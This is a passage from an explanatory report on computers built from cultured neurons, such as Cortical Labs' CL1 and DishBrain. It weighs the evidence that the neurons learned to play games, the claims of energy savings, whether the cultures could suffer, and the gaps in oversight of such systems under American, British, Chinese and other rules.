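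Buntz later ran the code about 600 times without any neurons, in two batches. In the main batch of 451 episodes, the player scored above a threshold he had set 27 per cent of the time with the signal intact, 7 per cent with random numbers in its place and 8 per cent with zeros. Scores varied widely with the random starting point. He concluded that the decoder was not simply ignoring its input, but added that a test without cells could not show that cells learn. His result also weakens Cole's first reply. A system with no living part did better with the signal intact, so the same pattern on a real CL1 is not evidence of learning by neurons.

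Buntz also pointed to Cole's remark that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it begins to play the game itself. In Cole's notes, this warning concerns an optional, more powerful decoder, but the video used the simple one. So the remark is weaker evidence against the demonstration than Buntz's first article implied.

Scientific American reports that the neurons and the algorithm together did better than the algorithm alone, but gives no figures. Even a large advantage would not show whether the neurons had learned or had only transformed the signal in a useful way. A fairer test would replace the culture with a mathematical model that responds to pulses much as neurons do but cannot change. If the living culture still did better, its ability to adapt would be the likely reason. The video is good evidence that the CL1 can connect neurons to a complicated game,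 but until someone runs that test, it is weak evidence that the neurons learned to play it.

### Does it save energy?

Cortical Labs claims that its machines use a fraction of the energy of other technologies, and the data centre plans depend heavily on this. In the simplest version of the argument, Guo notes that a human brain runs on about 20 watts and estimates that a silicon AI system with similar computing power would need at least a million times more. But a CL1 is far from being a brain, so his estimate doesn't show how much energy it would save.

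Published figures for the machine's power use vary. Live Science's *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available* gives "a few watts" at launch, and heise online's *CL1 is the first commercial computer with human brain cells* gives 20. According to Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, Cortical Labs now says a unit uses about 25 watts and a full rack 800 to 1,000. A full rack holds 30 units, so that is 27 to 33 watts each, including any shared equipment. Chong has said that the system uses less energy than a handheld calculator, which cannot be true of the whole machine if it draws 25 watts.

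It could be true of the cells. If a brain's 86 billion neurons run on 20 watts, then 800,000 neurons need about a fifth of a milliwatt. This is a rough estimate, since cultured neurons may be more or less active than those in a brain, but either way nearly all the electricity goes to the pumps, temperature control and electronics. A CL1 draws slightly more power than a human brain, which has about 100,000 times as many neurons.

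Low power is also different from efficiency, which depends on how much useful work a machine does with its energy. An AI rack can draw more than 100 kilowatts, a hundred times as much as a rack of CL1s, but it does work that no CL1 has been shown to do. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *DayOne Moves Biological Computing From Lab to Server Rack in Singapore* found no public benchmark in which the two kinds of rack performed the same commercial task. Stan points out that the August announcement from Singapore contained no energy figures, although DayOne had said in March that measuring performance and efficiency would be an early priority.

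To compare the energy efficiency of neuron-based and silicon computers, it would make more sense to give both the same task and measure the energy each uses to finish it than to compare calculations per watt. Calculations per watt is the usual measure for silicon, but neurons do not perform the arithmetic operations it counts.

Any comparison of energy use would also have to include the rest of the system. The CL1's 25 watts do not include the electricity used by the encoder, decoder and learning algorithm in the *Doom* project, which all ran on conventional hardware, or the energy needed to grow a new culture every six months. Cortical Labs advertises the CL1 as needing no external computer, which may be true for simpler experiments but was not true for *Doom*, its best-known one.

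Larger cultures could strengthen the energy argument, because pumps and heaters would probably use less power per neuron. A company that wants to deliver the promised energy savings therefore has a commercial reason to build larger cultures, and size is one of the features that worry people who think such cultures might one day have experiences.

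## Is there reason to think that such systems could suffer?

Nobody has good evidence that an existing neuron-based computer can suffer, and most researchers who have considered the question think it very unlikely. Some of their reasons get weaker as companies grow larger cultures and connect them to richer simulated worlds. The public argument began in 2022 with the title of the DishBrain paper.

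### What "sentience" meant in the DishBrain paper

Kagan and colleagues took their definition from the literature on the free energy principle, which counts a system as sentient if it is "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. The system must learn how the outside world and its internal states affect each other. It must also use what it senses to work out when to act and what the action will do. The team concluded that the cultures met this standard because the cultures improved at the game.

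This definition does not require feeling, and read literally it also seems to cover software. The algorithms that later competed with DishBrain took in the ball's position, adjusted their internal settings and chose moves accordingly, so with enough practice they would arguably count as sentient too. Few people who read that human brain cells in a dish were sentient would have understood the word in this sense.

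In March 2023 the journal that had published the paper printed an objection with 30 signatories, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote the letter, and the others commented on it and signed. It described a widespread negative reaction among scientists, argued that this reaction was legitimate, and objected mainly to the claim that a single layer of neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour. When the original paper appeared, the Science Media Centre (2022) had circulated a comment from the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones, who thought the work "super cool" but described the results as simple circuit responses.

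The DishBrain team replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023). They denied that they had tried to create a media buzz and wrote that they had meant "sentience" to be "deflationary", in keeping with a field that also gives technical meanings to "surprise" and "belief". They said they had added a clear definition after receiving comments on an early draft. They did not withdraw the word, but they acknowledged that their introduction had left out earlier work that the critics identified, and they agreed that misunderstandings should not drive the ethical debate. They proposed that future papers include glossaries and that the field eventually agree on standard terms.

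A concession from the critics is harder to find. According to the reply, they ended by calling the problem of defining intelligent behaviour and sentience important, and the DishBrain team agreed. Both sides therefore accepted that the terms were unsettled, but disagreed about whether it was acceptable to use one of them in a headline claim anyway.

The critics had the stronger case. The title did not include the technical definition, so it could mislead anyone who read no further. The team's claim that it took care to minimise hype is also hard to reconcile with a 2021 Cortical Labs post quoted in *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023). In the post, the company described its creation as lit with "the promethean fire of the human mind" and admitted that it did not know what it was making.

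Ethicists have mostly used "sentience" in the stronger sense, which involves feeling. Ishida and colleagues do too, although one of them, Kagan, was on the DishBrain team, which used the word for mere responsiveness. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) avoids the word because of this confusion and cites the DishBrain team as an example of the weaker use.

In people, one meaning can apply without the other. In a 2022 commentary written with ethicists, Kagan cited blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain respond to objects that they report not seeing. Milford and colleagues consider this a shrewd move, and blindsight does show that a response need not involve an experience. We can therefore learn very little from DishBrain's success at Pong about whether the cultures felt anything.

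### The case against sentience in present systems

The strongest reason to doubt that such systems could suffer is the structure of their tissue. In many theories of consciousness, circuits linking the cortex with the thalamus, a deep brain structure that relays sensory signals, are essential. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has an enormous number of neurons but seems to matter much less for consciousness. Milford and colleagues infer that the type and arrangement of neurons matter as well as their number. DishBrain had cortical neurons and supporting cells but no thalamus, so it lacked the circuits that these theories require.

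Neurons in a dish also lack a body. In animals, pain usually begins with nerve endings that detect damage, and it involves brain systems that make the animal want the damage to stop. A sheet of cortical neurons has neither. Brain tissue has no pain receptors, which is why surgeons can operate on the brains of awake patients. Kagan and colleagues could not even provide a substitute for proprioception, the sense of where one's body parts are, which an animal would use when moving a paddle.

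The cultures are also small. DishBrain had about a million cells, and its flat layout allowed far fewer connections than even a small animal's brain has. The perturbational complexity index is one way to judge whether this matters, and doctors can use it on patients who cannot respond. A magnetic pulse disturbs the cortex, instruments record the electrical response, and software measures how much the recording can be compressed. A widespread and varied response compresses poorly and gets a high score. The index has distinguished people who were awake from people who were asleep or under anaesthesia.

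Milford and colleagues doubt that DishBrain has a large enough network to score highly. This is only a prediction, and they add that any score would be hard to interpret, since even infants score differently from adults. A low score would therefore count against sentience without ruling it out.

Another argument compares organoids with brain tissue removed from people and animals. This tissue can be much larger than an organoid, has mature cells and a developed structure, and may even retain traces of memories. Yet Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrating neural organoids and AI* that scientists generally regard it as non-conscious, and they conclude that worries about the consciousness of today's organoids are at best premature.

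Comparing organoids with removed tissue is useful, but it relies on a general assumption about removed tissue that nobody has tested very thoroughly. Someone could consistently treat organoids as casually as removed tissue, or worry more about both. A culture in a closed loop can also spend months receiving signals that depend on its own activity, which removed tissue usually does not.

### Reasons for caution

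Some organoids contain as many neurons as a bee's brain, and the CL1, with 800,000, comes close. Ishida and colleagues call bees plausible candidates for sentience. If they are right, having only a million neurons does not rule out sentience in a culture. But the comparison does not show that an organoid is likely to be sentient, because its neurons lack the organisation of a bee's brain, which evolved to control a body, find food and avoid danger.

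The electrical activity of organoids is another reason for concern. Milford and colleagues cite evidence that ten-month-old cortical organoids produce several of the rhythms found in a living human brain, and that some organoids show activity very similar to that of preterm infants. Ishida and colleagues are more cautious about how mature the tissue is, and compare organoids only to parts of an early prenatal brain. Similar rhythms can come from quite different networks, so the recordings are weak evidence of a similar mental life, though they make it harder to dismiss organoids as inactive tissue.

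Theories of consciousness do not settle the question, because they can imply opposite conclusions about the same tissue. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how much information a system's parts produce together that they could not produce separately, so a small but densely connected culture could have a little consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory ties it to a network that makes information available across many specialised parts of the brain, and a culture has hardly any specialised parts to connect. Ishida and colleagues describe the implications of these two theories for organoids as completely divergent.

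Some of the missing parts may also be added soon. Researchers have already joined organoids into assembloids that model a sensory pathway involved in pain. Such tissue can transmit a signal about damage without anything feeling it, and Ishida and colleagues warn against confusing the signal with the feeling. But one of the simplest replies to worries about organoids was that they have no pain pathway, and that is no longer true of all of them. Ishida and colleagues also single out organoids designed to reproduce the brain's reward pathways, which may be necessary for suffering. FinalSpark's use of dopamine as a training signal is related, although exposing tissue to dopamine is far from giving it a working reward system.

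Harris and colleagues want people to spend less time on this subject, but they find the standard arguments against organoid consciousness "too simplistic". In their table of risks, they class consciousness as "possible", meaning that people have speculated about it but there is no evidence for or against it. That is a reasonable description of organoids in general, but it is perhaps too neutral for DishBrain, because the lack of a thalamus, a body and reward pathways is evidence against consciousness, though not conclusive.

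### Does experience need a world?

Some ethicists think organoids in a dish lack something more basic than a particular brain region, namely complex interaction with an external environment. Hyun and colleagues, as reported by Ishida and colleagues, argue that experience requires this interaction as well as neural activity. An earlier version of this idea treated organoids as less of a moral concern because they had no inputs or outputs.

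Neuron-based computers challenge the claim that cultures do not interact with anything. Kagan and colleagues built DishBrain to give neurons an environment, and they describe the closed loop as a form of "embodiment". They count a system as embodied if its inside is distinct from its outside and it receives feedback on how its actions affect the outside. A culture playing Pong meets this condition, and so do the mouse organoids that learned to balance a pole at UC Santa Cruz.

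A defender of the argument can reply that these interactions are not complex. The DishBrain culture received only the position of a ball and a signal after each hit or miss, and it could act only by moving a paddle. Even a simple animal receives information from several senses at once, and its movements change most of that information.

This reply works for DishBrain, but it changes the argument. The original version drew a clear line between tissue that interacts with a world and tissue that does not. The revised version depends on how much interaction is enough, which nobody knows. Engineers are also steadily increasing the amount, which makes the argument less reassuring. The CL1 has more input electrodes than DishBrain, and its users have connected it to *Doom*, although the pulses that reach the neurons carry much less information than the game on the screen.

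The claim that experience needs interaction is also open to question. People dream while almost cut off from their surroundings, and patients with complete locked-in syndrome can be conscious without being able to move at all. Experience therefore doesn't seem to require interaction at the time. Hyun's side could answer that years of interaction with the world shaped the brains of dreamers and paralysed patients, whereas an organoid has had none. That is more plausible, but a closed loop also gives a culture some history of interaction, though DishBrain's cultures seemed to retain little of it between sessions. A culture that retained its training for months would be a harder case.

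If experience requires interaction, putting a culture in a closed loop removes one reason to be certain that it has no experience. This is not a positive reason to think that it has any, because interaction alone is clearly not enough. A thermostat interacts with a room, and a program can play Pong without anyone suspecting that it feels anything.

The same culture can be in an open loop one day and a closed loop the next, depending on the software. If interaction matters morally, a reviewer who assesses a project only when the cells are grown would miss this change. This applies particularly to services such as the Cortical Cloud and the Neuroplatform, whose customers write the programs.

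### Could the random stimulation be unpleasant?

The DishBrain experiment used random pulses as a penalty after a miss. This does not settle whether the pulses could be unpleasant for the culture, and the best argument for taking that possibility seriously uses the team's own theory.

Milford and colleagues argue that such systems could suffer. They draw on a theory of consciousness that the neuropsychologist Mark Solms developed with Friston from the free energy principle. According to Solms, rising uncertainty feels unpleasant when it takes a system away from its stable state, and falling uncertainty feels pleasant. On this theory, a sufficiently complex version of DishBrain might find every miss a little unpleasant.

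They then apply four conditions for suffering from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who has called for a global moratorium on creating artificial systems that might suffer:

1. **The system can have conscious experiences.** Milford and colleagues doubt that DishBrain is complex enough, but think that later versions might be.
2. **It has a model of itself, so that an experience seems to be its own.** They consider this an open question. Self-models seem to have evolved to help organisms adapt to changing surroundings, and DishBrain does adapt.
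3. **It has preferences that events can frustrate, which puts it in a negative state.** They think that errors of prediction could produce such a state.
4. **It cannot step back from that state.** They see no reason to think that DishBrain could, because the ability to do so takes extra computation and seems to have evolved rarely.

They conclude that the experiment provides no clear evidence of suffering but is compatible with Metzinger's conditions for it. Two steps in their argument are weak. One is the inference from adaptation to having a self-model. Even if self-models help organisms adapt, it does not follow that everything that adapts has one, and many simple programs adapt.

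The other weak step is that Milford and colleagues count the feedback after a hit as information about DishBrain's internal state. In Solms's theory, the uncertainty that matters is about the system's own needs, such as staying warm and fed, as well as the outside world. But the feedback arrived through the same eight electrodes as the information about the ball, and the equipment kept the cells warm and supplied with nutrients whether they hit the ball or not. So even a supporter of Solms's theory could doubt that a miss was bad for the culture in the way the theory requires.

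The experimental results also fit poorly with simply equating surprise with displeasure. Cultures learned less from the silent pauses than from the random pulses. If greater disorder in the neurons' activity meant a worse experience, the pauses should have been the harsher penalty, and cultures should have learned more from them.

The more conventional explanation, in which the two signals strengthen or disrupt connections, does not require the culture to feel anything. A learning program can also change its behaviour after receiving a negative number.

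One experiment could test whether neurons avoid random pulses themselves. Researchers could reverse the signals, giving random pulses after a hit and regular bursts after a miss, and leave everything else the same. If the cultures got worse at the game, that would show that the pulses repel them wherever they occur. If they improved anyway, that would be evidence against the theory behind the penalty. Either result would show how the pulses affect the neurons' behaviour, but not what, if anything, the pulses feel like. Given the structure of the cultures, "penalty" is best understood as a name for the pulses' role in the experiment.

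### Does the question crowd out nearer problems?

Harris and colleagues think that speculation about consciousness draws attention away from more pressing problems. They think the subject is popular because a conscious miniature brain is easy to imagine, press releases and the media exaggerate early findings, and worries about advanced AI have spread to organoids. They would rather people worked on problems that have already occurred in related fields, such as mislabelled cell lines, biased data, privacy breaches and doctors relying too heavily on software. They accept that speculation can help identify warning signs, as long as it does not dominate.

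Sergiu Pașca, a neuroscientist at Stanford University, made a similar complaint to The New York Times (2025), saying that the publicity around computing with organoids had "gone way ahead of what's been done". Yet he was one of 17 scientists calling at the time for worldwide oversight of organoid research, and he wanted that oversight to reflect what organoids really are.

The complaint that discussing sentience distracts from nearer problems is partly right, but it applies less to neuron-based computers than to medical organoids. Most of the nearer problems that Harris and colleagues list arise when doctors use organoid data to treat patients. A company that rents neurons to programmers has few patients, so the status of the neurons makes up a larger share of the issues to discuss. A committee can also ask about signs of sentience and the origin of the cells in the same meeting. *2025 Asilomar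 Conference on Oversight of Neural Organoids* (Linkenhoker, 2026) lists possible sentience alongside the welfare of animals that receive human tissue and what donors should be told.

Harris and colleagues also state that people have walked back the claims about sentient neurons in a dish. The DishBrain team explained its claim and regretted some omissions, but it defended its choice of word. Frederic Gilbert, who co-wrote the Harris paper, had also co-written the 2022 commentary with Kagan, so the argument doesn't come entirely from outsiders, though that doesn't make it wrong.

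### The comparison with animals

Harris and colleagues would give priority to animals that clearly can suffer and have too little legal protection. Ishida and colleagues argue that it would be inconsistent to ban organoid research merely because an organoid might be sentient, while accepting the harmful experiments researchers already do on mice, which are certainly sentient, and on bees, which may be. A ban could even increase suffering if scientists went back to using animals.

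To obtain mouse neurons for the DishBrain experiment, the team killed pregnant mice. Those mice were far more likely to have suffered than the neuron cultures.

This is a strong argument against a ban, but not a reason to leave the cultures unexamined. In many countries, researchers need a committee's approval before they experiment on mice, and the committee weighs the harm against the likely benefit. Consistency would mean a similar review for experiments on possibly sentient organoids, which Ishida and colleagues think may be more reasonable than avoiding the research altogether. They would not extend this review to the many organoids that show no plausible sign of sentience. Which signs should count, and whether any culture comes close to being what the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls a "sentience candidate", depend on the thresholds that people have proposed.

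Embryo research is also a precedent. Milford and colleagues suggest that the Warnock committee based its 14-day limit on the embryo's potential to feel pain, but the committee chose the appearance of the primitive streak over a limit tied to feeling. A society can therefore restrict work on human tissue without any evidence of sentience. The usual reasons for protecting embryos do not easily apply to neurons grown from an adult's skin cells, because such a culture cannot develop into a person. But anyone who insists that the rules for these cultures be consistent with those for mice should explain why embryos are the wrong comparison.

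The benefits to weigh against possible suffering also differ. Ishida and colleagues suggest that, as an organoid comes closer to sentience, researchers should need a stronger justification and should have to show that no less troubling method would do. A laboratory that uses cultures to study epilepsy or to replace animals in drug tests might meet that standard. Cortical Labs has also named fraud detection as a possible use for its machines, but ordinary computers already do that.

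## Which laws and guidelines apply to them?

In the United States and Britain, a private company can usually grow human neurons from an established cell line, connect them to a computer and sell access to them without being legally required to get ethics approval for the neurons. (A cell line is a stock of cells that a laboratory can keep multiplying long after the original donation.) Both countries have many rules about human cells, but these protect cell donors, human embryos, and the animals that supply or receive the cells. A culture on a chip usually involves none of these by the time anyone switches it on. Companies' duties in Australia, Singapore and Switzerland are harder to establish. China has guidelines written specifically for organoids.

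### Rules that protect donors

The main American protection for research participants is a federal policy called the Common Rule. According to the National Academies' *The Emerging Field of Human Neural Organoids, Transplants, and Chimeras* (2021), it covers research funded by any of 18 federal departments and agencies. Review boards at research institutions apply it when researchers deal directly with a living person or use cells or information that they can trace to one. Work on existing cells falls outside the policy if the researchers cannot readily identify the donor. A laboratory therefore needs this kind of review if it takes skin cells from a known volunteer but not if it orders coded stem cells from a bank, even if the resulting neurons are much the same.

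When a board does review a neural culture, it mainly checks the donor's consent, the donor's privacy and any limits the donor placed on the use of the cells. Researchers must tell donors that others may reuse their cells without asking again once identifying details are removed and, where relevant, that someone may profit from the work. Federal rules do not require researchers to mention neural organoids to donors. Hyun and colleagues think researchers should, and warn against assuming that people whose cells are in a tissue bank specifically agreed to brain organoid research.

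The exemption for untraceable cells may not last. Leaders of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, have written that better DNA sequencing and linked databases are quickly making de-identification obsolete. If regulators began treating ordinary cell lines as traceable, many more neural cultures would need review, but only to protect donors.

Many research universities apply the Common Rule to all their research on people, whoever pays for it. A company that uses private money may have no such duty, unless it plans to submit the work to the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines.

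### Rules that protect animals

Animal research committees oversee only work with live animals. In the United States, the Animal Welfare Act covers research on warm-blooded animals, whoever funds it, but excludes birds, rats and mice bred for the laboratory. Another federal policy covers all live vertebrates, but only in work funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the NIH. A privately funded company that took neurons from laboratory mice could therefore fall outside both.

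British law is broader. It covers all living vertebrates, as well as cephalopods such as octopuses, and requires separate licences for the establishment, the researcher and the project.

In both countries, the review covers only the animal. Because researchers have to kill a mouse to get its neurons, a culture of mouse neurons may have gone through an ethics committee when a culture of human neurons did not, as happened with DishBrain. The committee is concerned with the mouse and has no particular reason to ask what happens to the neurons on the chip.

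### Stem cell oversight committees

Stem cell oversight committees, which seem like natural reviewers for neuron-based computers, grew out of a dispute about embryos. The National Academies recommended them in 2005 for research with embryonic stem cells, which scientists obtain by destroying an embryo. Their members are meant to include biologists, ethicists, lawyers and a member of the public from outside the institution. The recommendations were not binding, but many institutions followed them, and California and New York required review for state-funded research. The 2010 version exempted induced pluripotent stem cells from unidentifiable donors because no embryo was involved.

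Germany is the clearest example of a rule based on the cells' origin. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' 2026 report *Neural organoids*, German researchers may use embryonic stem cell lines only if they were derived before 1 May 2007, and a federal institute decides whether to license each project. These restrictions do not apply to induced pluripotent stem cells. If two German laboratories grew similar neural cultures, connected them to the same kind of chip and trained them on the same game, only the one that started with embryonic stem cells would need a licence.

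Kate MacDuffie of the University of Washington said in The Transmitter's *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation?* that some American committees have since widened their remit to all research on neural organoids and assembloids at their institutions. But others have disappeared or lack resources, and policies vary considerably between universities. The committees have no common forum and no practical instructions for turning general guidelines into review criteria. Whether a university scientist's work is reviewed may therefore depend on local policy, and a company would have such a committee only if it chose to set one up.

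### The stem cell society's categories

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) publishes the most influential guidelines in the field. The guidelines have no legal force of their own, but institutions, funders and journals use them. The relevant chapter, *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025), sorts research into categories according to the review it needs.

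| Category | What the society asks for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | No specialised review | Turning stem cells into particular tissues; reprogramming adult cells; most organoids |
| 1B | A report to the oversight committee, usually with no further review | Growing human eggs or sperm without attempting fertilisation |
| 2 | Approval in advance, then monitoring | Research on human embryos; all three-dimensional embryo models |
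| 3 | The research should not go ahead | Placing a human embryo model in a uterus |

The society puts neural organoids in Category 1A because it sees no "biological evidence to suggest any issues of concern", such as signs that organoids are conscious or feel pain. It adds that researchers should be aware of ethical issues that might arise as organoids mature for longer or as scientists join several together.

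This is a reasonable judgement about the organoids of 2021, when the society published the passage. But the exemption depends on a lack of evidence, and the society does not name any finding that would end it or ask anyone to look for one. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* argues that an exemption would probably stop being appropriate if evidence of possible sentience emerged. It also reports Julian Koplin and John Massie's view that scientists should consider the moral status of what they create instead of relying on its regulatory category.

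Flat cultures like those in the CL1 also seem to fall in Category 1A, because turning stem cells into a specific tissue counts as routine laboratory work. The society sorts cell cultures mainly by where the cells come from and what they might develop into, so adding electrodes, closing the loop or training the culture for months would not obviously move a project into another category. Someone could still argue that training neurons to play a video game is not routine. The passage on organoids was published before the DishBrain paper, when there was no published example of neurons playing a game.

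The society could have put neural organoids in Category 1B. Committees would then have received reports on the work without having to approve it, and might have noticed when projects became more ambitious. The society encourages reports on Category 1B research for this reason, since they may help committees identify cases that need full review later. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics similarly recommends that every research institution in Britain record which of its projects use neural organoids, which institutions do not do consistently now. It does not propose requiring permission for the work.

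The society is stricter about transplants. If researchers put human neurons into a living animal's brain, it wants the animal committee to bring in expertise on stem cells or developmental biology. It also says researchers should establish how a normal animal behaves, start with small pilot studies, and keep reporting to a committee that can change the experiment or withdraw the animals.

This is close to staged review, and it works because reviewers can compare a mouse that has human neurons with other mice. There is no normal version of a culture on a chip to use for comparison. Reviewers could compare new recordings of the culture with earlier ones, but there is no agreement on which changes should worry them.

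### What the National Academies concluded

A National Academies report divides research into work that can proceed under existing review, work that may need additional review, and work that should not proceed for now. It places most organoid research of 2021 in the first group because that research raised no new ethical or regulatory concerns.

The committee's distinctions between its neural organoid examples all concern the donor. Growing organoids from patients' cells to study disease and screen drugs could proceed, growing them when the donor's consent was ambiguous might need additional review, and growing them in violation of the donor's terms should not proceed. In the committee's examples of transplants, the possible effect on the animal matters too. For example, it suggests additional review for putting many human cells into the brain of a newborn monkey if this might alter the monkey's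 behaviour.

None of the organoid examples depends on the organoid's size, its activity or what it is connected to, and none is a neuron-based computer. The report is therefore good evidence that ordinary laboratory organoids caused little concern in 2021, but weak support for leaving a commercial device unreviewed. The committee also acknowledged that the research might raise ethical concerns beyond the scope of existing committees, and suggested that an advisory committee to the NIH's director might discuss them. The advisory committee can only make recommendations and does not review individual projects.

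Four years later, the organisers of the Asilomar meeting were less confident in these arrangements. Linkenhoker said they called the meeting partly because institutional committees and occasional reports from national academies could not keep pace with the science. The Transmitter reported that attendees nevertheless agreed organoids were still simple enough to need no immediate action. These views are compatible, since oversight can be too slow without having failed yet.

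### Must a company ask permission?

In the United States, federal law generally does not require a private company that uses established, de-identified cell lines to seek approval for growing neurons or connecting them to a computer. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes organoids made from induced pluripotent stem cells as largely unregulated at the federal level. It says that publicly funded work goes through several committees, while the limits on privately funded work depend largely on state law.

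In Britain, the Human Tissue Act 2004 regulates the removal, storage and use of human cells for research. It excludes material created outside the body, so it covers the original skin sample but not the stem cell line made from it or the neurons made from that line. Parliament passed the Act after scandals in which hospitals kept dead patients' organs without proper consent, and it had no reason to consider neural cultures. The embryo authority's remit also ends once scientists have taken an embryo apart and made a cell line. The UK Stem Cell Bank has a committee that approves projects using embryonic lines, but compliance is voluntary and the committee does not deal with induced pluripotent lines, such as those made from skin.

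This leaves decisions about neural organoids to university ethics committees, tissue banks and funders. A company with its own money and cells can avoid the ethics committees and funders. A tissue bank may still matter, because it can refuse to supply cells. The Nuffield Council wants British banks to refuse requests from abroad if the planned use would not meet British legal or ethical standards. That could give banks some influence over overseas companies, but only over those that need new cells.

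The Council considered and rejected immediate legislation. It concluded that neural organoids are models of the brain or its parts, not brains, and that a new law would be premature and disproportionate. It prefers national guidance written by a group from several disciplines, with regular reviews of whether a law has become necessary. It also asks the government to work out how to regulate new biotechnologies more quickly.

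**China.** China's *Human Organoid Research Ethical Guidelines* date from 29 April 2025, according to Zhou, Lei and Han (2025) in *Charting bioethical frontiers*. They say a national science ethics committee issued the guidelines, but *What counts as an embryo?* says the Ministry of Science and Technology did. It also reports that people regard the guidelines as binding despite their title. The Nuffield Council knew of no earlier ethics guidelines that focused on organoids.

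The guidelines call for specialised ethics committees and ask researchers to obtain consent and renew it when their work takes an unexpected direction. For neural organoids, they go further than the ISSCR by also calling for checks for signs of consciousness using several methods, including recordings of electrical activity. But they give no numerical thresholds, so a committee could receive a worrying recording and have no agreed way to judge it. They also may not cover flat cultures like the CL1's, since they are for organoids.

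**Japan.** The Nuffield Council's 2026 report described China's guidelines as the only existing guidance specifically on neural organoids, which implies that the Council knew of none from Japan. Since 2019, Japan has required researchers who want to inject human stem cells into animal embryos to get approval from both an institutional committee and a national one, but this requirement doesn't cover neurons on a chip.

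**Australia, Singapore and Switzerland.** In 2021 the National Academies found no national law, policy or guidance on creating neural organoids in any country, apart from rules on broad types of laboratory research that might include them. A general rule on human cells could still require a company to seek approval. That would depend on whether the rule continues to apply once a laboratory has turned donated cells into a cell line, and whether it binds companies as well as publicly funded institutions. British tissue law does not cover cell lines, and the American Common Rule mainly binds those who take federal money. In these three countries, each country's own law would determine both points.

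The Swiss provisions that the National Academies describe concern animals. A 1998 law forbids putting human embryonic stem cells into animal embryos but does not mention induced pluripotent stem cells, which did not yet exist. In 2006, most members of the national ethics committee opposed growing partial human structures inside animals, because the animal might develop a basic form of human experience. Neither deals with organoids connected to electrodes, which FinalSpark offers.

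Ishida and colleagues, whose working group met in Singapore in November 2024, explain that an organoid legally classed as a human subject would receive extensive human rights protections, while one classed as tissue or as an animal would fall under different rules. They left the details of national regulation for later, and chose not to examine neuron-based computers at length until they had settled the basic principles. They also warn that differences between countries encourage researchers to work where the rules are more permissive. DayOne has said that the Singapore site's expansion depends on regulatory approval, but that could mean permits for the building or its power supply.

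### Why embryo models get review and neural cultures do not

An embryo model is grown from stem cells and imitates part of early embryonic development. Embryo models and neural organoids often start from the same kinds of cell, and the same society writes guidelines for both. Its rules for embryo models have become much stricter.

Under the *ISSCR statement on ethical standards for stem cell-based embryo models (2020)*, researchers had to report work on models that could not develop into an organism, but did not need permission first. They could not keep models that might develop into one in culture beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak. The ISSCR's 2021 guidelines required specialised review only for "integrated" models, which contain both the embryo-like part and the supporting tissues an embryo needs.

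In August 2025 the society dropped this distinction. All research with human embryo models now needs specialised review, according to the Progress Educational Trust. The society also banned attempts to grow an embryo model to the point where it might survive outside a womb.

The organoid passage remains as published in 2021, as does every other section except the one on embryo models (ISSCR, 2025). A working group on embryo models made this targeted update, so the unchanged passage does not mean that the society re-examined neural organoids and decided they were still harmless. ISSCR says it intends to use the same approach for other changing areas of research, which could include neural organoids.

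Several things made it easier to write rules for embryo models. Many countries already protected human embryos by law, so the rules could depend on how closely a model resembled one. The known stages of embryonic development could be used to decide when work on a model should stop. There is also a specific act to forbid, which is placing the model in a uterus.

Neural cultures are neither people nor animals, which are the closest protected categories. They have no agreed stages at which work should stop, and no single step would turn one into a person. Patent law also treats them differently from human embryos. British authorities will not grant patents for commercial uses of human embryos, but neural organoids made from induced pluripotent stem cells can be patented like other inventions.

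These differences explain why neural cultures have no fixed limit comparable to the 14-day rule, but they do not fully explain why the cultures get no review at all. For embryo models, the society now recommends a review in which researchers must give a scientific reason for using the model, explain why a simpler one would not do, and propose a time limit. They must also report regularly to the committee, which can consider an extension only if it is up to date on the work. None of this requires the committee to decide whether an embryo model has moral status.

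A committee could likewise ask the company behind a neuron-based computer why it needs human neurons, why a smaller culture would not be enough, and when it plans to stop or seek approval again. The limit could be a set number of neurons or months of training instead of a stage of embryonic development. It would be somewhat arbitrary, but so are the proposed end dates for many embryo models.

The best objection to requiring review is that thousands of harmless experiments would need approval. Scientists use neural organoids to study conditions such as microcephaly and Alzheimer's disease, and there is no plausible sign that most of them feel anything. But the society has already dealt with a similar problem by basing the level of review for an embryo model on its complexity. It could exempt small, short-lived cultures and review larger or longer-lived ones.

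The society's present guidelines set no limit on how long researchers may keep neural organoids in culture, but the society considers an open-ended time limit "never appropriate" for an embryo model. The oldest documented neural organoids have been in culture for five years.

Even the stricter embryo rules depend on voluntary cooperation in some places. In Britain, the Progress Educational Trust and Cambridge Reproduction published a code of practice for embryo models that proposes an oversight committee and a register of projects. When the society updated its guidelines in 2025, the code's supporters were still looking for money to set up the committee and register.

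## What review did each system actually receive?

Public sources record only one ethics committee approval for the systems that Cortical Labs and FinalSpark built. A committee in Melbourne approved the use of the mice whose neurons went into DishBrain. There is no public sign that an independent body examined the human neurons' possible interests, or the signals used to train them, before any of these systems started running.

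Silence in public sources is weak evidence. Companies rarely publish their internal reviews, and the ethics statement in a journal article may be a single sentence. The table therefore uses four labels:

- Documented: a published ethics statement, methods section or contract records the point.
- Stated by the company: the company or a business partner says so, and nothing independent confirms it.
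- Nothing found: public sources neither record a review nor rule one out.
- Not established: the original papers' ethics statements may well record an approval, so the gap is no evidence that review was missing.

| System | What triggered review? | Who reviewed? | On what evidence? | What could they refuse? | What happened after approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DishBrain, mouse neurons | Use of live animals (documented) | Animal ethics committee (documented) | Nothing found | Use of the mice (documented) | Nothing found |
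| DishBrain, human neurons | Transfer of cell lines (documented) | The supplier, as party to a contract (documented) | Nothing found | Supply of the cells (documented) | Nothing found |
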